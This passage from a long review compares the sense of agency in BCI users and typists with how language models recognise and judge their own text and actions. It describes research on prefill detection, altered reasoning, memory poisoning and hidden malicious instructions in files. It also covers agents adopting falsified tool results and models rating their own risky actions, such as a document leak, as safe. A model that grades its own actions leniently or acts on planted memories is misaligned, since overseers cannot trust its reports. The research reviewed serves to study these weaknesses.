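so the forward model now works from the state and the command of d seconds ago. With a d of 0.5 seconds, feedback that arrives after 0.5 seconds produces no error, and only additional delay counts. A man with a brain implant, whose case Bertoni and colleagues report, is used to far longer lags. His BCI needs 1.2 seconds on average after the signal to start before it detects the movement he is attempting, yet he has a strong sense of agency over the movements it produces.

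People's reports about a delay also depend on the answers they can choose from. In *Sense of agency at a temporally-delayed gaze-contingent display* (Kim and Yoshida, 2024), participants searched for a Chinese character on a screen that was blurred except for a small window, which followed their gaze with a delay of up to four seconds. They could attribute the window's movement to "self", "delayed self" or "other". As the delay grew, they chose "self" less often, but they rarely chose "other" unless the window was replaying a recording. They apparently still regarded the delayed movement as their own doing. David and colleagues did not offer a "delayed self" option, so a participant who felt that a movement was their own but delayed had to attribute it either fully to themselves or to someone else.

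*Sense of agency at a gaze-contingent display with jittery temporal delay*, which used irregular delays, illustrates the same problem. Participants chose a category, such as "self" or "delayed", and rated their authorship on a scale. The share of "self" answers fell more steeply than the ratings, because many people switched to "delayed" while still feeling partly responsible. Counting only the "self" answers would therefore make delay seem more damaging than the ratings suggest.

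### Adding and removing the body's own evidence

The lack of bodily evidence in an ordinary BCI can strengthen the sense of agency when feedback is late. In *Removal of proprioception by BCI raises a stronger body ownership illusion*, Alimardani, Nishio and Ishiguro (2016) had 33 people operate the hands of a very humanlike robot while seeing them through a headset from the robot's point of view. In one session they grasped with their own hands, and a motion-capture system passed the movement to the robot. In the other they only imagined the grasp and used a BCI. The average agency rating was 4.11 out of 7 with motion capture and 5.18 with the BCI, although the BCI was slower.

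Alimardani and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the senses. People who moved their own hand felt it closing and saw the robot's hand close noticeably later. Some said it was like pressing a button to operate the robot, or like having another person imitate them. People who only imagined the grasp felt no movement that could conflict with the delayed sight of the robot's hand closing.

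However, the experimenters also artificially improved the BCI's results in both practice and the test, because poor control would have weakened the illusion. During practice, the display showed steadily rising performance to convince participants that they were learning to control their brain activity. The experiment therefore compares a real but late connection with a slower one that gave inflated feedback. Participants rated their own performance almost equally in both sessions (5.64 and 5.61), which suggests that the bias made the BCI seem as reliable as motion capture, but not more so. The experiment does not show how participants would have rated their agency with honest BCI feedback.

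With a different kind of BCI, researchers can supply evidence from the body and falsify it. A spinal injury had paralysed the man whose case Bertoni and colleagues report, and he had 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the right hand. When he attempted one of four hand movements, a computer recognised it and stimulated his forearm muscles to carry it out. In an earlier study of the same man, *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (2022), Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues sometimes replaced the movement with its opposite, such as closing the hand when he tried to open it. They could do this in his real hand, in a virtual hand shown on a screen in its place, or in both.

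When only the virtual hand moved, he said he had generated the movement on 93.8% of trials if it was the one he had attempted and on 5.2% if it was the opposite. When only his real hand moved, hidden from view, the figures were 97.5% and 8.8%. When the two hands made opposite movements, he said he had generated the movement on 68.9% of trials if his real hand made the one he had attempted, and on 52.2% if the virtual hand did. The feeling in his arm therefore influenced his judgment somewhat more than what he saw, even though his injury had left him with very limited sensation there.

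The false movement also changed some of the brain activity from which the computer was reading the man's command. Before his hand moved, activity in his motor cortex reflected the movement he was attempting. Within about half a second of the stimulator moving his hand the wrong way, the activity looked more like that for the movement the stimulator had produced than that for the one he had attempted. This made the decoder less accurate. A false picture on the screen had no such effect.

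Bertoni and colleagues later re-examined the trials with conflicting evidence. Which sense had been right explained only about 2% of the variation in his answers, so something else was influencing them. As with the volunteers in the sham trials, his answers were related to the timing of a brain rhythm shortly before the hand moved. His rhythm was in the motor cortex, at about eight cycles per second. In a separate task, he reported when his hand had moved, and he gave earlier times for movements he had triggered than for movements the stimulator produced at random. How early these times were was related to the rhythm in a similar way.

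These findings come from one man with two years of practice, and Serino and colleagues warn that his brain may have reorganised after the injury and that electrical stimulation does not feel like natural movement. Still, he completed hundreds of trials, and the effects of reversing the feedback are too large to be due to chance in his case.

### The thresholds side by side

| Type of mismatch | Size | Effect on reported control |
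|---|---|---|
| Late cursor, EEG-based BCI (Evans and colleagues) | up to 1 s | no measurable change |
| The same | 3.75 s | yes on 58% of trials, from 84% without delay |
| Reversed cursor, same BCI | full reversal | yes on 20–34% |
| Random cursor, same BCI | no connection | yes on 39% on average |
| Late virtual hand or late outcome, own finger (David and colleagues) | up to 0.6 s | fewer "me" answers, especially with a late outcome |
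| Late window, eye movements (Kim and Yoshida) | up to 4 s | gradual fall in "self", but "other" rare |
| Opposite movement seen, implanted BCI (Serino and colleagues) | full reversal | yes on 5.2%, from 93.8% |
| Opposite movement felt, same BCI | full reversal | yes on 8.8%, from 97.5% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Evans and colleagues asked about controlling a cursor, Serino and colleagues about generating a movement, and David and colleagues about whether the action was one's own or another person's. A reversed cursor could still drift the right way for part of a trial when the software misread the signal, while the man with the implant saw or felt one complete movement that was clearly right or wrong. This difference alone could explain why the cursor users felt more control under reversed feedback than he did. The delays aren't directly comparable either, because those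 in the BCI experiment were added to a lag that the users had already learned.

### Prediction, inference and weighting

The comparator model is one of researchers' three main explanations for these results. In this model, the prediction is made before the feedback arrives. This fits the finding that the feeling of control fades as the mismatch grows, and the lag equation can explain why it fades later with a slow device. The rhythm that Bertoni and colleagues found also suggests that something before the movement contributes to the feeling. Another possible explanation they mention is that natural movements may be more likely to start at a particular point in the rhythm, so BCI movements that happen to start there feel more natural.

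According to Wegner and Wheatley, people infer that they caused an event only after it happens. They do so when a thought came before the event (priority), fits it (consistency) and has no obvious rival as its cause (exclusivity). The cursor experiment varied consistency most directly. The arrow made participants think of a direction, and the share of time that the cursor moved that way determined their answer. Exclusivity may explain why participants could still answer yes when the cursor moved randomly, since they could see no other agent moving it. Users of a real BCI sometimes do suspect another agent. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), all seven participants reported only partial or low control, and some partly credited an algorithm.

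Alimardani and colleagues also mention an experiment by Wegner in which people kept still and watched another person's hands move where their own would have been. They felt some control over those hands if they heard instructions for the movements in advance. This feeling is hard to explain as the result of comparing what they saw with a copy of their motor command, because they had sent no command to those hands.

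A third group of accounts combines several kinds of evidence, or cues, such as the command, the sight of the outcome, sensations from the limb, and beliefs about how the device works. How much a cue counts depends on how reliable it is. Research on perception supplies a formula for this:

w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_j²)

Here w_i is the weight of cue i, and σ_i² is the cue's variance, which measures how noisy it is. The denominator sums over all the cues so that the weights add up to one. If the cues are unbiased and their errors are independent, these weights give the least noisy combined estimate.

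Suppose a BCI user has only two cues about how well the cursor follows commands: an internal signal from the imagined command, with a variance of 9, and vision, with a variance of 1. These numbers are invented for illustration. The reliability of each cue is the inverse of its variance, so the internal signal has a reliability of 1/9 ≈ 0.11 and vision has a reliability of 1/1 = 1. Vision therefore gets a weight of 1/(0.11 + 1) ≈ 0.90, and the internal signal gets 0.10. If the internal signal gives a rating of 4 out of 10 for how well the cursor follows commands and vision gives 8, the combined estimate is 0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 8 = 7.6, close to the visual estimate.

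If a third cue, the sensation of a moving hand, is added with a variance of 1, the reliabilities add up to 2.11, so vision and sensation each get about 47% of the weight and the command gets 5%. This helps explain how vision could dominate in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, where the hands lay still, yet count for slightly less than bodily sensation in the man with the implant. It also shows why losing a cue need not lower the sense of agency. The estimate becomes less certain, but the change in weights can move it up or down. Caspar and colleagues also measured agency by asking people to judge the interval between a key press and a tone. On average, these judgments did not differ between presses with the person's own finger and presses with the robotic hand. But they had no involuntary presses for comparison, so they could not show how strong the sense of agency was in either case.

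Like the comparator's formula, these weights do not depend on whether the action caused what the cue shows. A recording of a moving cursor is as sharp as a live one, so someone who does not suspect a recording will give it the same 90% weight.

### The objection from bodily movement

Christensen and Grünbaum (2018) argue in *Sense of Agency for Movements* that researchers have stretched the comparator model too far. They distinguish the narrow sense of agency, the experience of moving one's own body, from the broad sense, which extends to events outside the body. They argue that the model suits the narrow sense better, but nearly all experiments on agency manipulate an external event such as a tone or a cursor.

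They illustrate the difficulty with a car. A driver who turns the key expects the engine to start a moment later. A copy of the command to the hand may be enough to predict how the wrist will feel, but predicting the hum of the engine also requires some knowledge of cars, including how long they take to start. It is hard to see how a specialised motor mechanism would contain this knowledge. And if the prediction comes from general beliefs, comparing it with the outcome begins to look like Wegner and Wheatley's inference, in which a person checks whether what happened fits what they had in mind.

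Christensen and Grünbaum see a simpler possible explanation even for the narrow sense, in which the motor command alone produces the feeling of moving, without any comparison between predicted and felt movement. To decide between the two explanations, they tried to create a false sense of having moved. If a match between predicted and felt movement produces the feeling, a machine that moves someone's finger as expected should sometimes make them believe that they moved it.

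In their first experiment, nine people rested a hand in a device that could lift their index finger for them. They had to lift the finger at a green light and keep it still at a yellow one. People lift the finger by mistake on about a fifth of the yellow lights in such tasks, so participants had reason to be unsure whether they had moved. On half of all trials, the device moved the finger at about the time the person would have moved it. Participants claimed to have moved at a yellow light when their muscles had not been active on only 11 of the 3,600 trials, and on most of these the device had not moved the finger. They made the opposite mistake much more often, denying that they had moved when their muscles had been active. This happened on 104 trials, although one person accounted for 59 of them.

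The second experiment, with data from 14 people, tested whether participants would be more likely to mistake the device's movement for their own if they had already prepared that movement. A first light indicated which finger to prepare. A second light sometimes indicated a different finger, and the device could then lift the one they had prepared. If the plan had already generated a prediction, the lifted finger should have matched it. Participants were no more likely to say that they had moved the finger themselves.

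Defenders of the comparator model have a good reply, and much of it comes from Christensen and Grünbaum themselves. The device acted at a preset moment, but people's reaction times vary, so the timing may seldom have really matched. In the second experiment the two lights agreed on only 60% of trials, so participants may have waited for the second light instead of committing to the first. And when someone successfully holds still at a yellow light, there may be no command, and so no prediction for the device to match. Christensen and Grünbaum reason that copies of commands may arise earlier, during planning, but acknowledge that researchers do not know exactly where or when.

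They argue that finding no illusion is more likely if the command alone produces the feeling than if a comparison does. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the experiments were to produce an illusion in the first place. Suppose that, because of the poor timing, they had an 80% chance of finding no illusion even if the comparator model were true, and a 95% chance if the command-only model were true. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is very weak evidence. With precise timing, the ratio could be much larger.

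The answers of the man with the implant are hard to explain with the purest command-only model. He issued a command on every trial, but when both the virtual and the real hand did the opposite, he claimed only 7.6% of the movements. Christensen and Grünbaum also allow for a version in which the command produces a feeling and errors reduce it, which would fit his answers. They could add that his answers were about the movement that took place, and that he may still have felt himself trying.

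Their distinction between narrow and broad agency is better supported than the mechanism they prefer. In *Sense of agency is related to gamma band coupling* (Ritterband-Rosenbaum, Nielsen and Christensen, 2014), 12 people drew on a tablet without seeing their hand. When a computer generated the movement on the screen, they still said they had made it about half the time. Their hands were moving, so their mistake was about the cursor. It seems much easier to mislead people about what their movement did on a screen than about whether they moved at all, and with an ordinary BCI they have only the on-screen result to judge by.

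### The account that fits BCI control best

For BCIs that read signals through the scalp, the evidence favours a combination of cues in which the visible outcome has most of the weight. A comparator that relied on the decoded brain signal would not explain why people could feel more control over a cursor that reversed the signal than over one that followed it. Evans and colleagues prefer inference after the fact, which explains most of their findings, though they add that a combination of cues would also fit. A combination can also explain the results from the implanted BCI, where bodily sensation outweighed vision, and neural activity before the movement was related to the answer. It can include beliefs about the device, which would help explain why people felt less control over the virtual third hand once they knew the cap was off.

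This account's main weakness is that it fits so well because it is flexible. None of these experiments measured how noisy each cue was, so one can always choose the weights afterwards to suit the result. A proper test would first measure how precisely a person can judge the cursor's direction by sight, the hand's movement by feel, and their own imagined command without feedback. It would then use those measurements to predict how often the same person claims control when the cues conflict.

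## What people and language models retain of their own commands

Someone who uses an ordinary BCI has little besides the screen to judge by. Typists can also feel which keys they pressed, whatever the screen shows. In 2010, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump tested what typists do when the screen shows something different from what they typed.

### Typists who believed the screen

*Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* (Yong, 2010) describes three experiments. In the first, 22 good typists typed 600 words, one at a time, and saw their typing appear below each word. Occasionally, a program corrected a typist's error on the screen or displayed an error the typist had not made.

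The typists slowed down after their own errors, even when the program had corrected them on the screen, but not after errors the program had inserted. The slowing very probably came from evidence about the keystrokes themselves. People may slow down after any unusual event, but an inserted error looks just as unusual as a real one.

After the session, Logan and Crump asked the typists increasingly pointed questions, from whether they had noticed anything about the kind of errors they made to whether the computer might sometimes have typed a word correctly when they had made an error. Most typists had taken credit for the corrected words and accepted the inserted errors as their own. Even when asked directly, about 20% reported nothing unusual. The other answers are hard to interpret because a question that describes the trick can also suggest it to someone who hadn't noticed it.

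In the second experiment, another 24 typists said after each word whether they had typed it correctly, so their answers did not rely on memory of a whole session. They blamed themselves for about 70% of the inserted errors and took credit for about 90% of the corrected ones. Their typing still slowed after real errors, including those they had apparently failed to notice.

In the third experiment, Logan and Crump told the typists what the program would do and asked them to distinguish real results from false ones. The typists now recognised the inserted errors fairly well, but they still took credit for about half of the program's corrections.

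One possible reason is that typists have little cause to doubt a correct word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone mistypes 8 of 100 words, and the program corrects 4 of these and inserts errors into 6 other words. The screen then shows 10 errors, 6 of which the program inserted, so a typist who knows about the program has good reason to question each one. The program corrected only 4 of the 90 correct words on the screen, so someone who assumed they had typed all 90 correctly would be right about 86 of them, or roughly 96%.

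Logan and Crump explain their results with two control loops. The outer loop chooses the word and checks that it appears on the screen. The inner loop turns the word into keystrokes and checks the feel of the fingers. In the comparator model's terms, each loop has its own prediction and its own error. A false screen can change what typists say, which depends mostly on the outer loop, without changing their speed, which depends on the inner loop.

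### What a transcript preserves

An AI agent's transcript stores each tool call word for word. If the agent orders a transfer of £1,250 on 3 March, the transcript keeps the amount and the date, whereas a person who made the same transfer might later remember only that they had paid the rent.

A language model's transcript is nearly its whole record of its own commands. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. When they later asked for its choice, its answers ranged across all ten. The model had not written a choice down, so every run had the same transcript up to that point, and therefore the same internal state. When the researchers put a particular choice into the transcript and labelled it secret, the model gave that choice a probability of about 99.9%. A person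 who silently picks a number can usually name it a minute later, but a language model can do this reliably only if it wrote the number somewhere it can still read, such as in its reasoning.

The transcript does not show whether a command was carried out. The line that orders a bank transfer looks the same whether the bank made the transfer, rejected it or never received the order. The transcript also does not prove who wrote a line, because the software that runs the agent, or anyone with access to the stored files, can change the text in the model's turns. Developers do this when they use a prefill, which is text placed at the start of a model's reply as if the model had written it. The transcript is therefore more exact than human memory only if nobody has altered it.

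### How a model responds to its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that language models process their own text differently from other text. A model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), after computing a probability p for every possible next token. Entropy measures how widely these probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p log p

If the model assigns all the probability to one next token, H is 0. If it splits the probability equally between two tokens, H is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

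Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages, about the entropy of six equally likely tokens. This comparison alone proves little, because web pages are more varied than chat answers. G. and Lindsey therefore collected five models' answers to the same 20 questions and measured each model's entropy on all five sets. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one set had simply been easier to predict, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on that set.

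The effect was absent in the base version of Llama, which was trained only to predict text, and appeared with post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, which may sound like more than it is. A model's own answers consist of words it was likely to choose, so they could make its next prediction more certain without any representation of who wrote them. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to such a process. The surprise of an incoming token is

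S = −log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave that token beforehand. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. When a model samples its own tokens, their surprise equals the entropy on average. Text from elsewhere is often more surprising than that. G. and Lindsey appended tokens of varying likelihood to fixed texts and found that the entropy changed roughly as follows:

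ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The sensitivity, a, was similar for chats and web pages. A token that was more surprising than expected made the next prediction less certain. In chats, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

They then tested whether an internal signal of surprise causes these changes. They located the pattern of activity inside Llama that tracks how surprising the latest token was, and pushed it up or down without changing the text. The output entropy rose and fell with it. When they did the same with a pattern that tracks entropy, the output hardly changed.

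The difference S − H works much like the comparator's prediction error. A language model can therefore make this kind of comparison as it reads, even though the basic agent loop has no separate step for comparing an expectation with what arrives. But a stub's false "saved" should cause little surprise, because the agent probably expected that word.

### A topic settled before the first word

If a model has something like an intention before it answers, it could compare the answer with that intention afterwards. To look for such an intention, G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, 50 times each. One was to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The post-trained model chose the same topic much more often than the base model did, so the request alone had largely settled its topic before the first word of the answer.

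This is consistent with the failed secret choice among ten options, because the prompt in that case favoured no option strongly enough to settle the answer, while this prompt made one topic very likely. The model retains a leaning that the prompt produces, and it can compute that leaning again from the same prompt.

G. and Lindsey then started the model's answer with a few words on a particular topic, such as "Haggis is", taken from the model's own answer to a request to describe haggis. In all eight domains, the rest of the answer had higher entropy when the request left the topic open than when it asked for that topic. The base model showed the reverse. G. and Lindsey conclude that the opening conflicted with the topic the model had settled on. The entropy could also have been higher because "Haggis is" is an odd way to begin when someone has asked for a food of one's choice.

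### Changing the stored intention

Llama can also detect whether someone has prefilled its answer, if the prompt includes a warning about the possibility and a request for a verdict. To find out what the verdict depends on, G. and Lindsey used patching. A language model stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored results for the user's request with those from a different request, and left the written text unchanged.

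They did this in two ways:

1. The model answered the open request about a food freely, and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then replaced the stored results with those from the request to describe haggis. The model's answer no longer fitted what it had stored, and its verdict changed to "prefilled". They could produce this false alarm in all eight domains, at least for some timing of the patch.
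2. The researchers prefilled the answer with text about haggis, and the model correctly reported a prefill. They then inserted the stored results from the request to describe haggis, so that the text and the stored results agreed. Across the five domains they tested, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

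The patch worked even when the researchers applied it after the model had finished its answer and was about to assess the answer. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it assesses the answer.

The patching results are weaker evidence for a stored intention than they first appear. The request to describe haggis names its topic, so the patched model may only have checked whether the answer fitted the question, without using a stored intention. That can't be the full explanation, because haggis is also a good answer to a request for a food, and the unpatched model still detected the prefill.

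G. and Lindsey also split the patch's effect into two parts. The part within the patterns tracking surprise and entropy didn't change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. So the explicit verdict uses a different mechanism from the surprise signal that affects entropy. The typists' reports also didn't match their finger speeds, but that was because two kinds of evidence conflicted.

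Some of these experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B, and G. and Lindsey note that all their models were much less capable than the best available. Their prompts were simple, and they tested no agents. An agent's transcript alternates between the model's own text and large amounts of text from tools and files, and nobody knows what happens to the effects in such a transcript.

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) partly avoids the problem with the haggis request, because the question stayed the same. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

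In other runs, Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefill. The model then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the same pattern after the prefill, during the question about whether the answer was an accident, had no similar effect. Lindsey also used an unrelated word's pattern as a further control. So the model's answer depended on what had been active before the word appeared, and the model was not just more willing to say yes whenever "bread" was active.

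Lindsey presents this as evidence that the model consults its earlier activity, but stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable and that the method puts models in an unnatural state. A false outcome can mislead a person about what they did, but here the added pattern misled the model about what it had intended. The model therefore can't safely rely on its stored intention to check whether a text is its own.

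A model may also retain more than it reports. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, planted a concept in the stored results for an earlier part of a conversation with an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and then asked the model whether anyone had done so. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with a planted concept and 0.2% without one. Yet the model's later layers showed clear signs of the concept, which weakened in the last few layers. When the model first read an explanation of how a model might detect such a change, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with a planted concept and 0.8% without one. The same explanation made detection worse in a larger Llama model.

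### When someone alters the text

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) came closest to repeating the typing experiment with language models. Whenever one of 19 open models wrote "the" in an answer, a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Surprise at the following words rose in every model. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been replaced. In some replies, the models took the blame for the inserted word, as the typists had. One model apologised for writing "rowboat", and another explained its "scarf" as an attempt to be playful.

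The resemblance is limited because most of the replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. The typists also answered direct questions, while nobody asked the models what had happened. A stray "rowboat" would make any text harder to predict, whoever had written it, so the rise in surprise does not show that the models kept a record of the word they had chosen.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the written reasoning they gave to four open models, warned the models that it might have been altered, and asked whether it had been. The models did only slightly better than guessing, and often not clearly better, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. They did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. They were much better at locating an inserted step when it was irrelevant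 to the problem, which suggests they were detecting oddities.

Larger commercial models are better at recognizing text they didn't write when someone asks. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, first identified harmless preferences that each model expressed consistently, such as for independent over blockbuster games. They then inserted text that made the model appear to argue for the opposite. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was inserted, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompts, it detected 95% of the changes to its reasoning.

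The model often went back to its usual preference without disowning the inserted text, including in 28% of cases when that text was a complete earlier turn. This looks like the typists' slowing, in that the model's behaviour responded to a change it denied in its answer. But the model may simply have preferred independent games when asked again, whether or not it had detected anything strange. Wang and colleagues also found that an unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models disowned a text, while a conflicting preference mainly affected whether they went back to their own preference.

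Results were less consistent with records of agents fixing software. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a record as their own if the fix had worked. The typists, too, accepted false successes more readily than false failures. This can be a reasonable guess for a typist or model that usually succeeds, but it means that a claim of authorship is partly a judgement about the result. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of almost every record, including most of its own successful work. In another test, models told only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that someone had replaced an earlier turn.

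*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers calmly told 15 models that they had made a different choice from the one still visible in the transcript. Six models almost always corrected the error. Four accepted the false choice significantly more often if their first answer had contained no reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. An exact record helps only if the model checks it, and some models seem to check it more reliably when it includes their reasons as well as their choice.

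Agents that keep notes from one task to the next have another record that someone can falsify. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes how false entries in these notes can lead an agent to skip a safety check because it treats the check as already done. According to *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), an agent with a separate planning step tends to reject additions to its plan that are clearly unrelated to the task, but may accept ones that it could plausibly have planned. Plausibility is therefore a poor test of whether the agent wrote an entry, since a false entry can be as plausible as a true one.

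### Judging an action as one's own

A model can also judge an action differently when the action is presented as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes and uses of email. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn, as something they had just done, than when it appeared in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied.

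The bias was larger for bad work than for good. In randomly chosen pairs of one working and one faulty piece of code, the model rated the working one higher about 99% of the time when it rated code in a new conversation, 92% when it rated code from its previous turn, and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. In a test where the model had made code insecure by following malicious instructions hidden in the files, the bias made it five times more likely to approve the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own action.

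Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was usually strongest when the model had produced the action itself. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a label had a stronger effect. A model's tendency to stick to its first answer disappeared when researchers told it that the answer came from another model. The tasks differed, and telling a model that it didn't produce something may have more effect than telling it that it did.

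The typists were wrong about whether they had made a mistake, while the models in Khullar and colleagues' main tests really had performed the actions but judged them too leniently. For an AI agent, the two errors could reinforce each other, because an agent that reads in its own turn that it has completed a step may be less inclined to question whether it did the step properly. Khullar and colleagues did not test long tasks with many tool calls, where this would matter most. They note that developers can avoid such failures fairly easily by moving the action and the transcript to a new conversation for review.

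### Control state outside the model

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) offers a more general account of why an AI agent may have so little information about what it did. Brains evolved to control bodies, and they learn to predict because prediction improves control. The systems that choose the next movement continuously receive signals about errors, bodily state and uncertainty. A language model first learns to predict text, and engineers then connect it to software that turns some of its text into actions. This software controls which tools the model may use, when to repeat a failed call, what to store in memory and when to stop. Information about these steps reaches the model only if the software puts it into text. The title refers to Descartes' division between mind and body, but the argument is about design and makes no claim about minds.

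For example, if a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, the outside software might retry without adding this to the transcript, and the second attempt might return "paid". The customer would then have paid twice, although the transcript would accurately show the model's one call, followed by one confirmation.

The division also has advantages. Because every action passes through the software as text, developers can log it, restrict it or check it before it takes effect. The paper treats the division as a design choice and predicts that it will weaken as developers train models on the results of long sequences of tool calls, which would move decisions about retrying and stopping into the model. That could make agents more robust but harder to oversee. The argument is conceptual, with no new experiment, and the contrast with brains is limited because most of what the typists' inner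 loop detected also failed to reach their reports. The inner loop still slowed their fingers, whereas a log of retried payments has no effect unless someone has programmed the agent or its software to use it.

### Where the parallel with typists holds

People and language models are most alike in what they report about their own actions. Typists and language models can both accept an altered result as their own work even when another measure shows a response to the alteration. Similarly, AI agents can detect that a tool return is false and still repeat it. A more specific warning can improve detection in both typists and models, but Wang and colleagues found that warnings also led some models to deny writing text that nobody had altered.

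The comparison with typists is only suggestive about the mechanism. The typists' fingers supplied evidence that the false screen could not change. A language model's surprise comes from reading text that someone may have altered, so it depends on how unlikely the new text is. Suppose a typist types "form" and the screen shows "from". Both are ordinary words, but the inner loop can register the order in which the fingers pressed the keys. Now suppose an agent orders a tool to delete last year's draft report, and someone changes the transcript to name this year's. If both deletions fit the task equally well, neither should be much more surprising than the other. Stored traces of the original call might still reveal the change, but they disappear if the software has the model read the whole transcript afresh. The agent could then learn which file it had ordered deleted only from a record outside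 the transcript, such as the tool's log.

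## How often AI agents accept false tool results

False tool results can mislead an agent even when its record of its own commands is intact. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* measured how often agents repeat such results to their users. The researchers gave 14 language models three kinds of task, each with its own tool, and altered only the part of the tool's reply that was relevant to the answer.

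In the search task, agents answered 418 factual questions using a real web search. Another language model rewrote the search results to work in a chosen false answer. When an agent looked up the German chancellor, for example, the results might name Olaf Scholz, who had already left office. In the summary task, agents asked a sub-agent, a separate language model that does delegated work, to summarise papers and novels. One main claim in each summary was false, for example that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on convolution (it relies on attention). In the arithmetic task, agents wrote Python code to solve 300 problems, and a program changed the numbers the code printed.

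### Adoption and override

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content ends up in the agent's final answer, counting only cases in which the agent received it. Adoption is not always a mistake, because an agent that has never heard of the current chancellor has to rely on its search tool. The researchers therefore put every question to each model three times without a tool. The override rate is the adoption rate for the questions that the model got right at least two of those three times.

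| Tool (plausible false returns, average of 14 models) | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

On search questions that a model could answer correctly by itself, it gave the false result instead more than half the time. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving the altered results.

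Models varied widely around these averages. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, yet adopted the false number on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Muse-Glimmer-30B did so on fewer than 5%. Larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the opposite among small models. Their agents classified research papers by subject with the help of a neural network's predictions. The agents' agreement with the network rose from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. Part of this rise may be because very small models are worse at using a tool's reply.

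*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions to see whether they have the same weakness. The adoption rate was 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6. Override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%, but these are rough. Each model answered each question only once without the tool, so some of its right answers may have been lucky. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

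Agents in the search test had little chance of finding the truth with the same tool, because every result that addressed the question gave the same false answer, even if they searched again. It can be sensible to trust several sources that agree over one's own memory, especially about facts that change. Agents adopted false answers more often about fast-changing facts (76.6%) than about facts that never change (59.7%). But they still adopted more than half of the false answers about facts that never change, where a model has no reason to think its knowledge is out of date.

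Agents relied most heavily on a sub-agent's report when they could not see the document themselves. In an additional test, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using only a report in which one decisive sentence was false. They chose the false answer in 94.7% of cases, and the override rate was 91.9%. Some of the answers that the report displaced were probably guesses, which makes the override rate less alarming. Without the report, the models got only 40% of the questions right, and someone guessing among four options will be right at least twice in three attempts about 16% of the time.

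Errors also accumulate when a task needs several tools. In one set of problems, agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They solved over 98% with accurate tools, but only 20% to 26% when both tools returned false values. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents given persistently misleading feedback could do worse than the same agents given no feedback about the task.

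### How large an error agents accept

In the comparator model, an agent should reject an outcome once the prediction error is larger than some threshold. The arithmetic task is well suited to testing this, because the researchers controlled the size and direction of each error by a formula:

o′ = s × o × r, if d = +1

o′ = s × o ÷ r, if d = −1

r = 1 + p/100

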